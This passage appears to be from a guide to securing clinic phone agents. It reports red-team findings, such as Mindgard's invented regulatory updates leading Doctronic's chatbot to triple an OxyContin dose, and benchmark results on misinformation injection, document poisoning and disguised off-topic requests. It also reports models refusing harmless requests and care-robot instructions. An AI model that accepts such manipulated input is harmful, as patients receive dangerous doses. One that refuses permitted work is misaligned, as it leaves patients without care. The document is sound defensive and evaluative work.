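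One defence used a small language model to remove manipulative instructions from the user's message while keeping the clinical question. It reduced severe harm from direct attacks in all 13 models and barely changed the refusal rate for honest questions. Even so, no defence brought the rate of severe harm below 50.7%. Another defence, telling the model to prioritise the operator's instructions, increased severe harm from direct attacks in six of the 13.

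These percentages are probably too high. A language model graded the answers, and 27.2% of its grades for attacks weren't in a valid format. The benchmark counts all of these as harmful, as a precaution. Two clinicians graded 300 answers and agreed with each other 97.3% of the time on whether the harm was severe, but their agreement doesn't show that the language model graded correctly.

The test set was also small. The 8,515 gradings cover 13 models and five configurations, which is 131 attacks per model in each configuration. MPIB dates from 2026 but tested older models that anyone can download, so it can't replace a test of this year's commercial agents. Its harm scale is more useful to a clinic than its percentages, because the clinic can apply the scale to its own agent's replies.

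### Which false claims models believe

A study in *The Lancet Digital Health* by Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the wording and source of a false medical claim affect how often models accept it. According to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, the researchers took claims from social media, from real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added, and from 300 simulated cases that physicians had checked. They gave the models each claim once in neutral wording and ten more times, each with a different logical fallacy, such as circular reasoning.

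HealthExec reports a total of 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts, while *Can Medical AI Lie?*, from Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution, reports nine models and more than a million prompts. According to Open Source For You's *Clinical Language Bias Exposes Safety Gaps Across Open Source Medical AI Systems*, the models accepted about 32% of the false claims overall, but almost 47% of those in discharge notes and only 9% of those from Reddit.

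HealthManagement.org's *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation* reports that most of the fallacies made the models less likely to accept a claim. The exceptions were appeals to authority and slippery-slope arguments, which predict that one step will lead to disaster. Someone using a refill line might say "a senior consultant told me to double it" or "if I miss tonight's dose I'll end up in hospital".

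A user's false statements can also affect a model without a supporting document. HealthManagement.org's *How user framing affects medical AI reliability* summarises a 2025 study by Lim, Kang and colleagues in which confidently stated misinformation from users lowered the accuracy of medical answers. Commercial models gave better answers than open ones to begin with, but were more susceptible to this effect. A clinic therefore shouldn't assume that the model with the best exam score will be the hardest to mislead.

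### The Doctronic chatbot

Doctronic, a US telehealth company, runs a health chatbot open to the public and, since January 2026, a separate AI service that renews prescriptions in Utah. That same month, Mindgard, a British company that sells security testing for AI systems, tested the chatbot by giving it invented regulatory updates, which it accepted as medical fact. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* reports that the chatbot then tripled a dose of OxyContin, a brand of oxycodone, and described methamphetamine as an unrestricted treatment.

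Mindgard reported the problem to Doctronic's support team on 23 January and two days later received an automated message saying that the issue was resolved. Mindgard wrote again on 27 January that the flaws remained, but the ticket was closed again. A clinic buying an agent could ask its supplier who reads reports of such flaws.

Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle replied that Mindgard had made a chatbot generate unsafe text, but said this text "doesn't authorize a prescription". In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot*, he explains that the Utah service identifies the medication from the patient's records, can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed, and checks doses against outside clinical databases. Cases with unusual behaviour go to a physician. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, responded that his company could neither prove nor disprove that a different version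 existed.

Pavelle's argument is strong for refills. If the software that issues prescriptions never takes a dose from the conversation, a caller can't get drugs by persuading the chatbot. But the argument doesn't cover the other two things a caller may want. A chatbot that states a tripled dose has already supplied dangerous information, which a patient can act on with tablets she has at home.

When someone invents guidance, the risk is greater if the resulting text reaches someone else who doesn't know the guidance is false, such as a relative who receives a screenshot or a doctor who reads the agent's summary before deciding on a prescription. Axios notes that a malicious user could influence medical summaries this way. Pavelle told Axios that a physician reviews every prescription outside Utah, but that safeguard is useful only if the summary doesn't mislead the physician.

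### What the Utah service may do

The Utah pilot limits the service's actions more tightly than its conversation. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows the service to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The formulary, the fixed list of drugs the service may renew, has about 190 entries and also excludes injectable drugs and short courses of antibiotics.

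Physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes to a pharmacy and the next 1,000 afterwards, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) explains. In the final phase, they review only 5–10% of renewals, according to The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026). The fixed rules will then have to stop most improper requests without human review.

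The pilot was still far from that point in October 2026, when Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a doctor had to approve every renewal. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Nonalgorithmic cites state data, first published by the Utah broadcaster KUER, showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September. These figures don't measure how many requests were dishonest or how many of those the service stopped.

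Utah's AI office has received no reports of serious safety incidents. It concluded from its review of the pilot that the guardrails greatly limit the likelihood of harm to "typical users". That standard is reasonable for honest patients, but it doesn't cover drug seekers. An independent test of the refill service itself, in which testers try to obtain drugs outside its rules, would be much better evidence than either Mindgard's test or a count of incidents.

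Critics of the pilot have mainly worried about medical risk. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that 11 members of the state medical licensing board asked for a halt because automatically renewed drugs can have side effects or interact with other drugs. The state kept the pilot but removed two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

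The office's May memorandum also proposed extra screening for some of the remaining drugs. For example, before renewing a blood thinner such as apixaban, the service would ask about bleeding, recent operations and other medicines, and a "yes" to any question would send the request to a physician. Someone determined to get the drug can answer "no" to everything, as can an otherwise honest patient who fears losing her tablets. The memorandum's other proposal for these drugs was to require current laboratory results on file, which is harder to defeat because the evidence doesn't come from the person making the request.

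Utah has since allowed another company, Nolla Health, to go further and let an AI system start treatment for acne. The system has no earlier prescription to check the patient's account against. HealthDay reports that it can prescribe only eight medicines, all applied to the skin. This much shorter list partly makes up for the missing check.

### Facts the caller can't change

*When Helpfulness Backfires* tested models with illogical requests about common drugs and found that they often complied even when they had the knowledge to see the error. A clinic therefore shouldn't rely on what the model knows, and can instead require every dose limit, interaction and contraindication (a reason not to use a drug in a particular patient) to come from a source outside the conversation.

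The agent would query a drug database the clinic trusts and base its answer on the result. Before the agent speaks, a separate check compares each drug name and dose in the reply with the database. If a caller mentions a new guideline, the software searches the approved sources for it. If it isn't there, the agent keeps to the existing advice and offers to pass the question to a pharmacist.

The pharmacist can also check whether the caller is right and the database is out of date. But the agent must not add the caller's claim to its reference material, and should remove an invented guideline from the model's input once a check has rejected it. Otherwise the claim may still affect later answers, as it did at turn six in most of Lee, Jun and colleagues' dialogues.

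An approved source also needs protection from tampering. MPIB's indirect attacks put false text in documents the model was supposed to trust, and Llama-3.1-70B gave severely harmful responses in 37.5% of these attacks. Only authorised staff should be able to edit the clinic's reference material, and letters that patients upload should never be added to it.

Even a perfect source can't show whether a drug suits a particular patient. For instance, a database may give the usual maximum dose of a blood pressure drug, but it won't show that this patient's kidneys have deteriorated. The agent can read out general information from the source, but it should refer a patient's request to change their dose to a clinician.

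### A list the caller can't argue with

A formulary, or fixed list of permitted drugs, works like the access lock on patient records. After the conversation and before the refill, ordinary software checks the requested drug against the list and sends requests for unlisted drugs to staff. The refill tool should accept only the reference number of an existing prescription. If it has no field for a dose or a new drug name, the model can't enter a false one, however persuasive the caller is.

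Leaving controlled drugs off the list removes the main reason to manipulate a refill agent. Like AWS's pharmacist rule, it also makes honest patients who take these drugs wait for a member of staff. For most clinics this is worthwhile if the wait is short. A patient who suddenly runs out of some controlled drugs can become seriously ill.

Pavelle doubts there is much of a black market for statins, the cholesterol drugs on Doctronic's list. The same is probably true of most drugs on the list, but people misuse some drugs that aren't legally controlled, and a caller can stockpile an ordinary drug by refilling it too often. The software should therefore also enforce a minimum interval between refills. A pharmacist can make an exception if a patient really has lost their tablets.

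### What the agent writes down

A caller whose request is refused may still get a false claim into the clinic's notes. Suppose she tells the agent that her doctor doubled her dose last week, and the agent summarises the call for staff as "Dose doubled last week, patient needs early refill." Her claim then reads like a clinical fact. The *Lancet Digital Health* study suggests that this change of style is dangerous, because models accepted false claims about five times as often from discharge notes as from Reddit. A second AI system could well give the note more weight than it would have given the phone call.

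The agent's note should attribute the claim to the caller and put the result of any check next to it: "Caller says her doctor doubled the dose last week. The record shows no change since March." Software can keep the claim and the result in separate fields so that a later summary can't easily merge them. The note should also include any drug the caller asked for by name and any change in her stated reason after a refusal, in her own words where possible. A label such as "drug-seeking" would add the agent's guess about her motive, which the next reader might mistake for a clinical fact.

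The same format protects a patient who is telling the truth. If her doctor did double the dose and forgot to record it, the clinician reading the note can see what to confirm before correcting the prescription.

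## Attempts to pull the agent off topic

A scheduling agent usually runs on a general-purpose language model, so it may also be able to write a poem, do a child's homework or argue about an election. Some callers discover this by accident and others try to exploit it. To limit off-topic use, the operator first has to define the agent's scope, meaning the requests it should handle.

### Defining the scope

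A scope definition can be a written description of the agent's purpose, a list of allowed tasks or a list of forbidden subjects. A scheduling agent's allowed tasks might be booking, moving and cancelling visits and giving directions to the clinic, and its forbidden subjects might include politics and legal advice. A model can compare the caller's message with any of these definitions and decide whether to let the message through.

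*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches at Uber, using synthetic messages to and from four agents that handled office documents, workplace chat, banking and travel.

| Scope definition | Off-topic messages caught | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| General description | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| Allowed tasks | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| Allowed tasks, revised once | 93.5% | 3.6% |
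| Forbidden subjects | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Revised allowed tasks and forbidden subjects | 96.8% | 8.2% |

The forbidden list did badly because nobody can list everything an agent shouldn't do. The hardest messages were requests that would have been proper for a different agent, such as asking the banking agent to book a flight. A clinic's scheduling line gets similar requests when patients ask it to explain a bill. Using both lists caught a few more off-topic messages but more than doubled the share of legitimate messages blocked. That is a poor tradeoff for a clinic, since most off-topic talk does little harm.

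The comparison probably makes the allowed list look better than it is, because the researchers labelled the test messages according to the same list that the guardrail used, and revised the list after studying its errors. None of the four agents was used in healthcare. Uber reports that in production the guardrail blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate messages.

Pal and colleagues describe a practical way to build the list of legitimate requests. A language model drafts it from the agent's code, tools and instructions. The guardrail then runs on live traffic without blocking anything, so staff can add requests the draft missed.

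The agent also needs somewhere to send requests that aren't on the list. In *Build a voice agent that won't go off script*, a guide from the voice-software company LiveKit, Campbell (2026) warns that an agent without such a route will improvise. His example agent, a hotel receptionist, offers to pass these requests to the front desk.

### One topic classifier, step by step

*A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) describes an early classifier that Singapore's Government Technology Agency built to detect off-topic messages. The classifier takes the operator's instructions and the user's message, and estimates whether the message is relevant to the instructions. The same classifier can therefore serve a scheduling agent and a billing agent without retraining.

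The researchers used GPT-4o to write the training examples, because a new service has no real conversations to learn from. It produced more than two million pairs of instructions and messages, about half of them off topic, and the researchers used a small subset. For a healthcare policy assistant, a question about the policy would be on topic and a request for a Python program off topic. The examples included very short messages and messages in several languages.

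The researchers trained two versions. One converts the instructions and the message into separate embeddings before combining them, while the other processes the instructions and message together as a single text. Each version outputs the probability that the message is off topic.

The operator then chooses a threshold. Suppose a request for a poem scores 0.95 and a remark about a grandchild scores 0.6. With a threshold of 0.9, the agent declines only the poem. On synthetic data, the single-text version's probabilities matched observed frequencies well, but a clinic would need to check this on its own calls.

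On 17,201 synthetic test pairs, the single-text version caught 99% of the off-topic messages, and 99% of the messages it flagged were off topic. It took about 0.03 seconds per pair, fast enough for a phone call. However, the experiments were mainly in English and tested each message without the rest of the conversation.

### Results on harder messages

Synthetic digressions often make a test too easy. *CantTalkAboutThis* (Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues, 2024), a study from the chip company NVIDIA, inserted digressions into synthetic conversations with task-specific assistants. In banking conversations, GPT-4 Turbo turned away 74% of the digressions that GPT-4 had written but only 52.5% of those that human experts had written. For a model that NVIDIA trained for the task, the rate fell from 99% to 75%.

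The human digressions were closer in topic to the preceding message. For example, after an agent confirms a flight to Miami, asking for a good book changes the subject abruptly, while asking about beaches near Miami changes it subtly. At a clinic, a subtle digression is often a reasonable question, such as whether to eat before a scan, so the agent should answer it from approved material or pass it on.

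Questions from real users are difficult for classifiers too. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained a small model at JPMorgan to detect off-topic questions to a chatbot about a cash management product. On 200 real questions, 46 of them off topic, the model was right 76% of the time. Always answering "on topic" would have been right 77% of the time.

Macro F1 is a fairer measure here because it gives the on-topic and off-topic classes equal weight, and it is higher when a model finds more of each class with fewer false alarms. The trained model scored 0.66, GPT-5.2 scored 0.45, and always answering "on topic" would score about 0.44. GPT-5.2 might do better with a carefully written prompt, since Lakara and colleagues had another language model write the one they used. Both models' scores are far below the near-perfect scores on synthetic data.

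Callers can also disguise an off-topic question as part of the agent's work. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models the instructions for 21 different agents. The plain off-topic questions came from an exam-style test, and a language model rewrote them to resemble requests the agent should accept. The table gives results in English for models that newer ones have since replaced.

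| Model | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised ones refused | Legitimate questions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.9% | 99.2% | 94.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95.1% | 95.2% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 63.4% | 99.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 97.6% | 92.7% | 64.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69.7% | 4.2% | 99.6% |

The last column shows that GPT-4o mini refused more than a third of legitimate questions, although its other results look safe. One of the 21 agents was a medical scheduler. A smaller test ran that agent on three open models, which accepted between 69% and 94% of legitimate questions. The best of them refused only 57% of disguised off-topic questions.

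When a reminder to follow the operator's instructions was placed after the user's message, Llama refused 85.4% of disguised off-topic questions, up from 4.2%, and accepted almost as many legitimate ones as before. The same reminder cut the share of legitimate questions that Gemma-3-27B accepted from 74% to 37%. A clinic should therefore test any such change on ordinary patient requests before using it.

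### What off-topic use costs

Every reply uses computing time, and a request that triggers tool calls uses more. Campbell warns that a model can get stuck repeating tool calls because it keeps retrying after an error or because a hostile message pushes it to repeat an action. His example allows at most five calls before the agent must return to the caller. In a clinic, repeated tool calls could also tie up appointment slots.

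Off-topic calls take up staff time if the agent transfers them. A busy clinic would do better to transfer only those that might concern a patient's care and let the agent decline the rest, such as a request for a poem.

The agent may also say something embarrassing in the clinic's name. Sreedhar and colleagues cite a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a car for $1. Lei and colleagues mention the Air Canada case, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer about bereavement fares. The case shows that a company may be held responsible for what its agent says, though a scope check wouldn't have prevented this mistake because the passenger's question was on topic.

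Answering one off-topic question can also make an agent more likely to answer others. Lei and colleagues gave models acting as a human resources assistant one disguised off-topic question that they were likely to answer, then tested them on more off-topic questions. Llama-3.3-70B's refusal rate fell from 68.9% to 2.8% for disguised questions and from 99.6% to 53.0% for plain ones.

Answering one off-topic question may therefore make an agent easier to mislead later in the call. The experiment measured only how the agent responded to further off-topic questions, so it doesn't show that getting the agent to write a poem helps a caller obtain a patient's address. An access lock on the record would work the same way no matter how many off-topic requests the agent had answered.

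### Four messages to a scheduling agent

A topic classifier measures relevance, which is a poor guide to intent. The following messages all depart from scheduling to some extent.

| Message | Within scope? | Evidence of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| "Not Thursday, my grandson's in the school play. He's the donkey." | Partly | None |
| "Write me a poem about my knee." | No | Very weak |
| "Which party ruined this clinic? Go on, say it." | No | Weak at first |
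| "Can you move Tuesday's visit? My chest has felt tight since this morning." | Partly | None |

The remark about the grandson is useful because it rules out Thursday. An agent that discarded the message as small talk would probably offer the wrong day. Some patients, especially lonely ones, talk about their families for several minutes, which raises semantic drift. Modulate lists off-topic discussion and manipulation of the agent as separate behaviours, which is sensible because a chatty patient shows only the first.

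A caller who asks the agent for a poem is most likely joking or curious. Misuse becomes more likely if the caller keeps rewording the request after a refusal, or goes on to ask about the agent's instructions or someone else's appointment.

A political question could come from a prankster who wants to record the agent taking a side, or from a patient whose operation the clinic has just cancelled. A caller who dictates the exact words the agent should say is more likely to be a prankster. In both cases, the agent should decline to take sides and offer to help with the appointment.

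### Chest pain comes before scope

The fourth message is different because the patient may be having a heart attack, and a scope check can do serious harm by leaving that unaddressed, whether it blocks the message or lets it through. If it blocks the message, the agent tells her that it handles only appointments. If it lets the message through because moving a visit is an allowed task, the agent may book her for Friday and end the call.

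A strict scope rule is likely to block a whole message when only part of it is out of scope. Pal and colleagues tested messages that combined a valid request with an out-of-scope or hostile one, and their guardrail blocked 92.2% of them. This may suit a bank, where the out-of-scope part might be an attempt to steal data. It may suit a patient-facing agent less well, because patients often mention a symptom while asking for something else.

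A clinic's software should therefore check urgency before it acts on scope:

1. The urgency check reads the message and the recent conversation, looking for signs of an emergency such as chest pain, trouble breathing or a suicidal statement. It ignores whether the request is in scope.
2. If it finds one, the software suspends the booking and starts the emergency route, a fixed procedure that the clinic's clinicians have approved. For the patient with the tight chest, a US agent would tell her to call 911 and alert a nurse. For a suicidal statement, it would connect the caller to a clinician or the 988 crisis line.
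3. Tuesday's visit stays in the calendar until a member of staff has dealt with it.
4. The result of the scope check counts only if the urgency check finds nothing.

The two checks can run at the same time, provided the urgency result takes priority. Uber's guardrail outputs a single token, and in load tests 90% of its checks finished within about 61 milliseconds, excluding network delays. An urgency check of similar size would fit within the 240 milliseconds we calculated earlier as left in the phone agent's time budget.

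The agent shouldn't delay emergency help with a long interview. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test for health agents, normally calls for two or three targeted questions before an agent recommends a level of care. In an emergency, its scoring rules let the agent skip extensive questioning if it connects the patient's symptoms and history to the urgency.

The route must also stay open to callers who haven't passed the identity check or have already been flagged. A prankster could fake chest pain to reach a nurse, but that would waste only a few minutes, and a patient could die if the agent ignored a real emergency.

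Some urgent messages are on topic. "Cancel all my appointments, I won't be needing them" may come from someone who is moving away or from someone who is thinking of suicide. A topic classifier would approve the message, and the agent would cancel the visits. The urgency check therefore has to cover on-topic messages too, and in this case the agent should ask what has changed before it cancels anything.

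*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes a customer-service agent with a separate component that looks for signs of vulnerability and directs the customer to suitable help, such as a specialist team's phone line. The system's input filters block messages that aren't in English. In a clinic, a filter like that would have to run after the urgency check, or the agent might refuse a patient who reports chest pain in Spanish.

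The order matters just as much when several agents share the work. In *Agentic-AI Healthcare* (2025), the medication agent is instructed to escalate chest pain immediately. Another set of instructions groups "medical advice, symptoms, jokes" as non-scheduling content. If a scheduling agent treated all three alike, a patient's safety would depend on which agent she reached.

### Measured failures in health agents

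Mukherjee and colleagues report that patients mentioned at least one symptom in 2.74% of scheduling calls to Hippocratic AI's deployed phone system. At that rate, a practice with 300 scheduling calls a day would get about eight such calls, few enough for a nurse to speak to each of those patients. In one call, a patient described several falls, a blow to the head and severe weakness, and the agent transferred her to a member of staff instead of booking a routine visit.

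Hippocratic AI's audits also give error rates for decisions about escalating to a human. GPT-4o erred in 15.0% of cases, the company's main model alone in 7.4%, and the full system with its specialist models in 0.07%. The difference supports a separate urgency check, although the company was testing its own product against an older model.

The tables don't separate missed emergencies from unnecessary transfers, and a clinic needs to know how often each happens. The 0.07% escalation error rate also looks less impressive given how few calls needed a human. The system escalated 0.77% of connected calls, so if both rates count all connected calls, it made about one escalation error for every eleven calls it escalated. Hippocratic AI classified all of these errors as causing no harm.

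## How honest callers are mistaken for hostile ones

Hostile callers are rare on a patient line, so a detector can classify nearly every caller correctly and still flag more honest callers than hostile ones.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose 10,000 people call a clinic and 0.5% of them, or 50, are hostile. A detector that catches 90% of hostile callers and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones will flag 45 hostile callers and 199 honest ones, so only 18% of the flagged callers are hostile. If the developer cuts the false positive rate to 0.2%, the detector flags about 20 honest callers and the hostile share rises to 69%. Catching all 50 hostile callers while still flagging 2% of honest ones would raise the share only to 20%.

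These inputs are illustrative. The nearest thing to a real base rate is an estimate from Pindrop, which sells fraud detection for phone lines. According to BetaNews' *Deepfakes pose growing fraud risk to contact centers*, Pindrop expected one in 730 calls to contact centres to be fraudulent by the end of the year. The estimate covers contact centres in general, not clinics, and it leaves out pranksters because it counts only fraud. Pindrop also benefits if fraud looks common.

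| Share of callers who are hostile | False positive rate | Hostile callers flagged | Honest callers flagged | Share of flagged callers who are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 45 | 199 | 18% |
| 0.5% | 0.2% | 45 | 20 | 69% |
| 1 in 730 | 2% | 12 | 200 | 6% |
| 1 in 730 | 0.2% | 12 | 20 | 38% |

A German study of a live service, *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* (Lange, Mardi and colleagues, 2026), examined all 2,035 conversations from the chatbot's first 129 days. Software flagged 212 of them. Clinicians reviewed 45 of the flagged conversations in detail and confirmed a critical event in five. These flags mostly concerned the chatbot's answers, not the users' intent, but the results show that staff may have to read many flagged conversations to find a few serious problems.

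A detector that scores each message separately has more chances to flag an honest caller as the call goes on. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of honest messages and its errors are independent, it flags 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%, of honest callers over ten turns, and 9.5% over twenty. The errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because a speech recogniser that misrecognises someone's accent in one turn will probably do so in the next. Fewer than 4.9% of honest callers are then flagged over ten turns, but the same people are flagged in call after call.

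### Patients in pain

Patients who take opioids for chronic pain may insist on one drug or run out early, just as drug seekers do, and clinicians already confuse the two. In *They think you’re trying to get the drug*, a Canadian interview study, patients reported that staff sometimes called them addicts and denied them care after a single problem, such as losing tablets or coming in a day early. *Labeled as “drug-seeking”*, written by nurses, adds that staff may dismiss patients just because they know about pain drugs or prefer a particular one. It also cites research showing that people of colour are labeled drug-seeking more often.

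*Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record* found that medical notes about Black patients were more likely than notes about white patients to contain stigmatising language. The gap was 2.16 percentage points in its analysis of substance use and 2.11 points among patients with diabetes. Notes about Black patients were more likely to include the word "narcotics" in the substance use analysis, and words such as "refused" and "noncompliance" in the diabetes analysis.

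Even cancer patients can be mistaken for drug seekers. *The Stigma Surrounding Opioid Use as a Barrier to Cancer-Pain Management* reviews studies suggesting that a patient's class and race influence whether clinicians consider their pain legitimate. A developer who trains a detector on staff notes, or on past decisions about which patients were drug seekers, could therefore easily build these judgements into it.

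A detector could look at the patient's circumstances instead, since a dose that is alarming for one person is routine for another, but current guardrails do this poorly. *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 5,001 scenarios that paired a patient profile with a prescription. The guardrails relied on the wording and on whether a profile was present, not on the facts in it.

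Most of the models raised fewer false alarms when they had to check each field of the profile themselves. Giving them the completed check did not help as much. Training with an additional reward improved the detection of unsafe prescriptions in some models but increased false alarms in others. The benchmark tests medication safety, not callers' intent, but a refill detector that ignored the patient's history would make the same kind of error.

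### Callers the software mishears

Some honest callers are flagged because software transcribes their speech incorrectly. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) cites a study in which software got 15–34% of words wrong for older adults with normal cognition, depending on the task, and 23–34% for a group with memory complaints, mild impairment or dementia. Speech recognition software also does worse with people who have Parkinson's disease, Down syndrome or dysarthria (unclear speech caused by weak or poorly controlled muscles).

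A small difference in the error rate per word can become a large difference in how often honest callers fail an identity check. Suppose a date of birth takes four words and the agent allows three attempts. If each word has a 15% chance of error and the errors are independent, an honest caller fails all three attempts 11% of the time. If the chance of error is 23%, the caller fails 27% of the time. These figures are rough, because a date may be easier to recognise than free speech and errors tend to repeat, but they show why a fixed limit on attempts affects some patients much more than others.

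Accents and hesitation add to the problem. *Beyond WER* (2026) cites evidence of persistently higher error rates for non-native accents and a finding that Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, correctly transcribes only 56% of disfluent words, such as "um". Second-language speakers use such fillers more than twice as often as native speakers.

*ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025) summarises research in which speech recognisers did much worse on phone and video conversations than on text read aloud, and made especially many errors on short responses such as "okay". In a study of people with schizophrenia and related disorders, the errors disproportionately affected the patients' speech.

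After a misunderstanding, most people repeat themselves or rephrase. A detector may classify this as persistence, particularly if the agent has just refused the request. If the software transcribes the same date of birth in three different wrong ways, the caller also appears to be guessing. Entering the date on the keypad avoids this error.

### Relatives and frightened callers

A daughter calling for her father can sound like an impostor even when HIPAA permits the clinic to talk to her. Relatives tend to call for patients who can't easily call the clinic themselves, so a detector that often flags relatives makes it harder for some of the frailest patients to get care.

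Frightened callers may interrupt, exaggerate and demand an immediate answer, which makes them sound like someone trying to pressure the agent. The agent needs to recognise their distress without treating it as hostility. *CG-Probes* (Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues, 2026) defines separate scales, developed with oncologists, for medical urgency, psychological urgency and the sensitivity of the topic. The psychological scale grades what someone expresses, so a calm statement that the patient no longer wants to live gets the highest grade, and dramatic wording alone does not raise a grade.

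Two oncologists graded the same patient queries on this scale, and their agreement was 0.96, where 1 is perfect. On real queries, GPT-5.4 scored 0.98 against the oncologists' final grades. A much faster method, which computes a single score from the query's embedding, reached 0.81.

The queries were Czech searches on a cancer centre's website, not phone calls. Very few expressed suicidal intent, so the researchers had to generate most of those examples. Still, the results suggest that software can separate distress from tone. A patient line could send the distress score to a nurse and keep it out of the suspicion score.

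### Alarming questions asked in good faith

A patient who asks, "My cousin told me to take four at once. Is that right?" is repeating dangerous advice to check it, but a safety classifier could still flag her question. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its classifier sometimes confused mentioning a sensitive subject with endorsing harmful behaviour. The classifier also flagged harmless requests when the text began with a typical jailbreak phrase, so a patient could trigger it by pasting in a letter if someone had added such a phrase at the top. Some of the apparent errors were debatable, because reviewers could reasonably have labelled the text unsafe.

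*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested three filters on 1,100 dangerous medical requests and 1,000 harmless questions from medical exams. The last column of the table applies these results to a line where 0.5% of callers are hostile.

| Filter | Dangerous requests blocked | Harmless questions blocked | Share of blocked callers who would be hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
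| Llama Guard 3 | Over 98% | 6.4% | 7% |
| ShieldGemma | Over 98% | 1.3% | 27% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 46% | 0.1% | 70% |

Llama Guard and ShieldGemma catch almost the same share of dangerous requests, but Llama Guard blocks five times as many harmless questions. A clinic that compared only the catch rates would see no reason to prefer one over the other. OpenAI's filter rarely blocks a harmless question but misses more than half of the dangerous ones. All three might perform differently on a patient line, because the harmless questions tested were carefully written exam questions and the dangerous requests were about subjects such as poisoning, not impersonation.

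Classifiers that judge intent have done worse on harmless questions that sound dangerous. In *MultiTurnPSB*, Sheoran and Hao (2026) instructed two language models to judge a message by its purpose rather than its wording. Claude Sonnet wrongly flagged 16% of 100 harmless prompts, and GPT-4.1-mini flagged 45%. The prompts came from XSTest, a collection of safe questions designed to resemble unsafe ones, so the rates overstate how often these models would flag ordinary callers. They may be a fairer guide to how the models would treat the question about the cousin's advice.

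### Refusals without a flag

Over-refusal is when a model refuses a harmless request. It can happen even when no detector is running, because the agent's own model has learned to decline some subjects. The caller may not notice any difference between this and being blocked by a detector.

Recent models rarely refuse plain requests for health information. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 610 conversations about mental health. Claude Opus 5 refused to answer in ten (1.6%), Claude Fable 5 in three (0.5%) and the others in none. Opus 5's refusals were concentrated in questions about psychiatric medication and requests written from a clinician's point of view. Even a low overall rate can therefore be a problem for a refill line, where many callers ask about medication.

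A caller's language can also affect whether a model refuses to answer. Among 400 GPT-4o answers per language, *HealMed* (2026) recorded no refusals in English, six in Swahili (1.5%) and eight in Zulu (2.0%). Newer models had overall refusal rates of less than 0.1%. *CARES* (Chen et al., 2025) found that many models refused safe medical questions because of unusual phrasing, which is a concern for callers who don't speak the clinic's language well.

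Refusals are much more common when a model has to act. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested whether 72 models would carry out harmless instructions to a care robot. The models refused 11.9% of them on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. The models that refused more harmless instructions were not noticeably better at rejecting harmful ones, so over-refusal is not simply a by-product of safety. A patient-facing agent also acts for its callers, so a clinic should measure how often it refuses bookings and refills as well as questions.

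### What a wrong flag does to a patient

If the agent wrongly flags someone who wants to move an appointment, she may lose a few minutes waiting for a receptionist. For a patient whose pain medication runs out tonight, a delay could lead to severe pain or withdrawal. *Occurrence of Stigmatizing Documentation Among Hospital Medicine Encounters With Opioid-Related Diagnosis Codes* cites research linking stigma against patients who misuse opioids with delayed care, undertreated pain and leaving hospital against medical advice. That research is about how staff treat patients, so it doesn't show how much harm an automated flag would add.

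A blocked caller may also miss advice that the agent would otherwise have given. In Li and colleagues' tests, one model on its own scored 96.2% for responding to dangerous requests with safe and useful guidance. Adding Llama Guard cut the score to 1.3%, because the filter sent a bare refusal before the model could suggest a safer alternative. An honest patient caught by the filter would get the same refusal. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in mental health support, warns that refusals can add to someone's distress and make it harder for them to find care.

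If the flag reaches the medical record, it can affect the patient's next visit too. A doctor who reads "suspected drug-seeking" may not know that an automated score produced the label, or that most callers with such a score were honest. The patient may then stop calling, or hide information she expects staff to hold against her. The nurses in *Labeled as “drug-seeking”* describe this as mutual distrust between staff and people who use drugs.

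### US nondiscrimination rules

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal funding. *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (2024), a regulation at 45 CFR 92.210, prohibits providers from discriminating through software and other tools used in care. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure any of the protected characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

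The regulation is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to cover gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, and 92.210 is not among them. A press release from HHS (2026) states that the rule's core protections remain in effect. How actively the department will enforce them is less certain. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*, written shortly before the 1 May 2025 compliance date, said that reorganisation and changing priorities had made HHS's intentions unclear.

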